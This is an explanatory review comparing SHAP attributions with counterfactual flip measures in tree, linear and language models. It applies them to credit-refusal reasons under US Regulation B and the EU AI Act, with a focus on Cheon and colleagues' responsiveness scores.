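The study attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can learn but a linear model can't. If income depends on education and experience in combination, XGBoost can learn that, but a logistic regression has to approximate it with separate effects. Agreement between tree-based and linear models fell to 0.29 on datasets with more than 50 features, which might have more interactions. However, the study used different SHAP algorithms for the trees and the logistic regression. If the algorithms treated missing features differently, that could account for part of the gap.

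A separate experiment on 20 datasets compared pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds. The SHAP rankings within each pair were identical, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.37. The study concludes that random variation in training explains none of this difference. But it used XGBoost's default settings, under which every tree uses all the data and features, so both seeds probably produced the same model.

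Retraining can matter in other settings. Caraker and colleagues compared 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset in which many features measure almost the same thing. The SHAP order of worst perimeter and worst area, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, reversed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. For three other highly correlated pairs, the order reversed in 28% to 42%. Published studies had reported these orders as findings.

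These results suggest that switching from one tree model to another can change a SHAP ranking more than replacing the score with the class. For roughly normal data, a Spearman correlation of 0.68 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5, well below Albini's 0.89. The comparison is rough because the datasets and baselines differed. Neither study measured flip distances, so the results don't show that flip distances would be more stable.

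A lender with several good models can check whether the explanation for a particular applicant is likely to depend on which model it uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* suggests averaging the correlations between the models' SHAP rankings for that applicant. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5.

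### Language models

There is much less evidence about language models. Two tests in the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) could compare Shapley scores for words with class flips. One removes the highest-scoring word from each text and measures how often the label changes. The other removes words in order of their scores and records what share of the text must be removed before the label changes. One obstacle to running these tests on large models is the amount of computation. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, put it at 100 to 1,000 model calls per text for SHAP or LIME.

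In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) came close to a direct comparison, using classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. They asked a larger model, OLMo2-7B, to rewrite a text until BERT's label changed. After each failed attempt, they gave OLMo2 feedback, such as the words with the highest SHAP scores. In other runs, they gave it the lowest-scoring words, random words or no feedback. The table shows how often the label changed. For the last two columns, BERT judged how one sentence (the premise) related to another (the hypothesis), and OLMo2 rewrote only one of them.

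| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Lowest SHAP scores | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| Highest SHAP scores | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |

The words with the highest SHAP scores did best only on news topics, where they barely beat random words. Averaged over the four attribution methods Wang and colleagues tried, pointing to important words worked about 1% better than pointing to unimportant ones. They conclude that important words consistently work better, but for SHAP the unimportant words did slightly better on average. The experiment is only weak evidence against SHAP, because OLMo2 often rewrote whole sentences instead of changing only the words it was given.

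*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares two measures of flips, necessity and sufficiency, without using Shapley values. It ranked the three features that language models cited as reasons for a decision by each measure. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.35 when the models recommended an adviser and 0.38 to 0.87 when they monitored prompts. So even a perfect ranking by one measure could be a poor guide to the other, although rankings of only three features are very coarse.

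Giving the model a rule makes the test more controlled, because the researcher knows which words decide the label. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, did this with language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. These models can score the 512 altered copies of a text needed for SHAP in about one to three seconds. Delaunay told them to label a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". If either word is enough and the note contains both, a test that removes one word at a time misses both.

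SHAP considers combinations of words, but its results depended on whether it explained probabilities or log odds. When two words each support the same answer, removing one may hardly affect a probability that is already close to 1. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two warning signs lowers the probability of an urgent label only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the log odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8. Delaunay used an extension of Shapley values that measures interactions between pairs of words. With log odds, it identified 89% to 100% of the rules in which any one of several words was enough, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 82% with probabilities.

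## Which features should a person refused credit be told about?

A lender that gives a refused applicant only three or four reasons has to decide which features to leave out. If SHAP and a flip test rank her features differently, the reasons she gets depend on which method the lender uses. American law requires lenders to give reasons, and EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, but neither prescribes one way of ranking features.

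### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B sets out what lenders must do under the Act. Under its section on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, so the lender can't just say that her score was too low.

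The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

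The commentary describes two ways of choosing the reasons and allows others. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The group can be all applicants, or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark. For a linear score, each shortfall is the size of her negative SHAP value for that factor, with that group as the baseline. Using people who barely passed resembles CF-SHAP, in which Albini and colleagues compare an applicant with similar people in the other class.

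The two groups can produce different reasons. For example, the earlier applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for two years and scores 0.38 against a threshold of 0.5. Each £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to her score, and each year in the job adds 0.04. The group averages in the table are invented.

| Comparison group | Average income and time in the job | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on time in the job | Main reason |
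|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | £32,000; 5 years | 0.02 | 0.12 | time in the job |
| All applicants | £45,000; 4 years | 0.15 | 0.08 | income |

Both methods are acceptable, and neither involves checking which changes would have got her the loan.

The duty to give reasons remains in force in late 2026. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July, but the three listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern this duty. They removed the test for practices that unintentionally harm a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for particular groups.

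The CFPB withdrew two circulars on algorithmic credit decisions, from 2022 and 2023, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency had told lenders with complex models not to use the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or too general. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to a CFPB notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

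The withdrawal probably matters less than it might seem, because the circulars were policy statements about an existing regulation. The commentary still requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they scored, and it makes no exception for complex models.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't define these elements, so they could be the features that lowered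 her score or the ones that, if different, would have changed the result.

It is also unclear whether a refused borrower can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July, postponed the rules that classify and regulate one group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. That group includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies already, but the rules that classify these credit systems as high-risk do not. The amendment also seems to exempt systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly,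 so a bank could keep an old credit model outside these rules for years.

She may still have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the consumer federation BEUC, describes a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had judged a woman financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice required the company to explain the procedure and principles used to reach that result. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR may be more useful to many borrowers.

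BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to help people recognise breaches of their rights and complain about them, and has called for official guidelines. Such explanations may need to include different features from those meant to help someone get approved next time.

### Two readings of a reason

A reason for a refusal can mean a feature that lowered the score or a feature that would have changed the decision if its value had been different. The two methods in the American commentary use the first meaning. But the withdrawn 2023 circular, summarised in JD Supra's *Creditors Using AI Underwriting Must Provide Specific Reasons for Adverse Action*, described the notices as a way to expose discrimination, help people correct a lender's mistakes, and show them how to improve their credit status.

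The main argument for the first reading is that it helps people detect discrimination and mistakes. An applicant who has never paid late can dispute the record if she is told that late payments counted against her. The most important feature for detecting discrimination may be one she can't change. Seung Hyun Cheon, Sorelle Friedler and Berk Ustun give an example in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. Their model approves applicants who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000, and refuses everyone else.

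An older applicant with large savings can't do anything to get this loan, so a list of features she could change to get it would be empty. With the 160 people in the example's data as the baseline, SHAP applied to the class gives her age −0.41 and her savings +0.16. The attribution correctly singles out her age, and she may want to complain, since American law restricts how lenders may use age.

The second reading is better for someone who wants to apply again. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that she can't in general work out from a SHAP value what a small change to a feature would do. If the notice names only features that lowered her score, she might spend a year improving one of them and be refused again.

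However, the second reading can leave a lender with nothing to report. Suppose an applicant has a loan in default and also has no home, job or guarantor. Under the four-feature rule, no single change would get her the loan, but a list of the features that lowered her score would still include these serious problems.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that both kinds of explanation, which highlight a few features and withhold the rest, depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. To be useful, the highlighted changes have to correspond to things people can actually do, and the lender needs a fair way to compare changes in different features. The explanation also assumes that a feature matters only to this decision, although a change that helps someone get a loan could harm another part of her life.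 Finally, the model has to stay the same until she applies again, and increasing a favorable feature must never lower her chances.

The applicant with a score of 0.38 shows how the first of these assumptions can fail. The bank tells her that £12,000 more income would have been enough, so she finds a new job that pays exactly that much more. The extra income raises her score by 0.12, but her time in the job drops from two years to zero, which lowers it by 0.08. She scores 0.42 and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was correct about the model, but it changed her income while keeping her other features the same, which she could not do.

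Barocas and colleagues also worry that this gives lenders power, because when many explanations are possible, the lender chooses which one the applicant sees, and she can't tell what it left out. This objection applies to both readings, as the two comparison groups in the American commentary show.

### Responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues developed a measure for the second reading that takes account of what people can change. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to it that lead to approval:

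$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } R_j(x) \text{ that the model approves}}{\text{number of inputs in } R_j(x)}.$$

Here $R_j(x)$ is the set of inputs the applicant could reach by changing feature $j$. If she can't change the feature, the set is empty and the score is 0 by definition. For a refused applicant, the score is a flip frequency computed over feasible changes only.

Someone has to write down which changes are feasible. She can't choose her age, her number of late payments must be a whole number, and she can't have a savings balance without a savings account. A change can also have side effects. If she keeps an account open for another year, she also gets a year older, and both changes affect her score. The same approach could handle the applicant who changed jobs, if the bank had included the link between a new job and time in the job.

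In Cheon and colleagues' main example, the model refuses credit to a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. The table shows every input she could reach by changing one feature.

| Feature changed | New value | Decision | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2 | approve | 2/3 |
| | 1 | refuse | |
| | 0 | approve | |
| Guarantor | yes | approve | 1 |
| Age | none possible | | 0 |

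The guarantor ranks first because the only feasible change to that feature gets her approved. Two of the three changes to the number of loans would also get her approved, but the score of 2/3 doesn't show which ones. Paying off one loan gets her approved, but paying off two doesn't.

When the features have a limited number of values, a solver can list every feasible change. Otherwise, the program draws feasible changes at random and estimates the score from them. If every feature scores zero, either the applicant has to change several features together or no feasible change would get her the loan.

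Cheon and colleagues include only constraints that nobody could dispute, and describe the resulting score as an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness, but the true score can be higher. If this applicant can afford to pay off only one loan, the only change she can make leads to approval, so her true score for loans is 1 instead of 2/3. A score of zero is more reliable, because if no change to a feature leads to approval, ruling out some of those changes can't alter that.

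Like any flip frequency, the score also depends on which changes are included. If a bank approves anyone who earns more than £42,000, income scores 0.58 when the feasible incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and about 0.96 when they go up to £1 million. Neither score is a good guide to an applicant's chances of getting a pay rise.

One suggested extension is meant to help lenders highlight easier changes by weighting each change by its difficulty. However, the published formula adds up the difficulty of the successful changes, so a feature scores higher when those changes are harder. Ranking features from lowest to highest score would put those with no successful changes first. A lender would need a different formula, and would also have to know how hard each change is for a particular applicant.

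### What SHAP and LIME told refused applicants

Cheon and colleagues used three public lending datasets to measure how often attributions name responsive features. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models to predict repayment, and divided continuous features into categories so that they could check every feasible change. The table shows what the refused applicants would have had to do to be approved.

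| Dataset | Model | Change one feature | Change several | No route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC | random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German Credit | logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| German Credit | random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
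| GiveMeCredit | logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| GiveMeCredit | random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GiveMeCredit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

On HELOC, the share of refused applicants with no route to approval is more than twice as high with XGBoost as with logistic regression. A better explanation can't help these people, although a different model might. Both shares are best-case figures, because some changes that are possible in principle would be out of reach for a particular applicant.

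Cheon and colleagues then listed the top four features for each refused applicant, following the CFPB's advice on how many reasons to give. With logistic regression on HELOC, SHAP's list contained no responsive feature for 77.3% of applicants, and LIME's contained none for 92.7%. But 59.0% of all refused applicants had no responsive feature to list, because changing any single feature would not have got them the loan. Among the 41.0% who did have one, SHAP listed at least one for 55% and LIME for 18%.

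The next table gives the results for logistic regression on all three datasets. The estimates for random lists come from the number of features in each dataset and the average number of responsive features the study listed for applicants who had at least one.

| Share of lists with at least one responsive feature | HELOC | German Credit | GiveMeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
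| SHAP | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| LIME | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
| Four features at random (estimate) | 8% | 14% | 27% |
| SHAP, changeable features only | 29.7% | 34.9% | 66.9% |
| LIME, changeable features only | 23.2% | 40.6% | 44.0% |

SHAP did much better than chance on HELOC and GiveMeCredit, so its values contain some information about which features are responsive. On German Credit it failed for every applicant, although nearly three quarters of them could have got the loan by changing one feature. Only 9 of that dataset's 36 features are changeable. An applicant's fixed characteristics can account for much of the difference between her score and the average, and SHAP does not exclude them.

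Removing the fixed features from the lists brought SHAP to 92% of the ceiling on GiveMeCredit, 72% on HELOC and 47% on German Credit. This simple step is worthwhile for a lender that wants to give advice, but it isn't enough, because the lists still often named features that a person could change without getting the loan.

The raw success rate can also mislead about which model SHAP explains better. On HELOC, SHAP identified a responsive feature for 17.7% of the applicants XGBoost refused, compared with 22.7% for logistic regression. But only 25.3% of the XGBoost group had a responsive feature, so SHAP identified one for 70% of the applicants who had any.

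The study's scoring is harsh on SHAP and LIME in that it counts a list as a failure if no feature on it would lead to approval when changed alone, even if changing two of the listed features together would. On HELOC, more than a third of the people refused by the logistic regression needed a combination of changes, and the results don't show how often SHAP listed the features in such a combination.

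Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only responsive features, but they do so by construction, so this result isn't evidence that the method performs well in practice. This restriction also means that 59.0% of the people the logistic regression refused on HELOC would get no list. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with no route to approval and notifying the model's developers or a regulator instead. For people who need several changes, they suggest adding a warning that changing one feature may not be enough.

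An American lender couldn't replace its notices with these lists, because every refused applicant is entitled to reasons. It also can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant is unable to change it. A better notice would first give the main features that lowered her score, so that she can check them and complain if necessary. It would then state which feasible changes would have got her the loan, or that none would have.

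### When more income leads to another refusal

Telling a person the name of a responsive feature can still be poor advice. Cheon and colleagues repeated part of the study on GiveMeCredit with continuous features, using an XGBoost model that refused 23,459 people. They tried 500 random feasible changes to each changeable feature.

One refused applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. She would have got the loan at 66% but not at 55%, even though using less credit normally looks better to a lender. If a notice named credit use without giving these ranges, she might pay off more of her debt than necessary and still be refused.

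The direction in which a feature must change can also be surprising. SHAP listed monthly income for 48.1% of refused applicants, and income was responsive in about a fifth of those cases. But in 10.7% of cases, only a lower income would have led to approval. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would have had to earn at least 581 less to be approved.

Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME explanations included even one feature that could reverse the decision when changed alone, kept it reversed past some threshold, and had to move in the direction most people would expect. No explanation consisted entirely of such features.

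Much of this comes from the model. If lowering an applicant's income would lead to approval, a responsiveness score is correct to include that change, but the bank should question its model before recommending it. In a logistic regression whose features enter the model directly, moving a feature further in the direction that helps never reverses an approval, though that direction can still be counterintuitive. A bank that keeps XGBoost could count only changes that reliably lead to approval and go in a sensible direction, and tell applicants how large a change they need.

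American lenders don't have to include the amount or the direction. The applicant who earned 4,100 could receive a lawful notice that listed only "income", get a pay rise, and be refused again.
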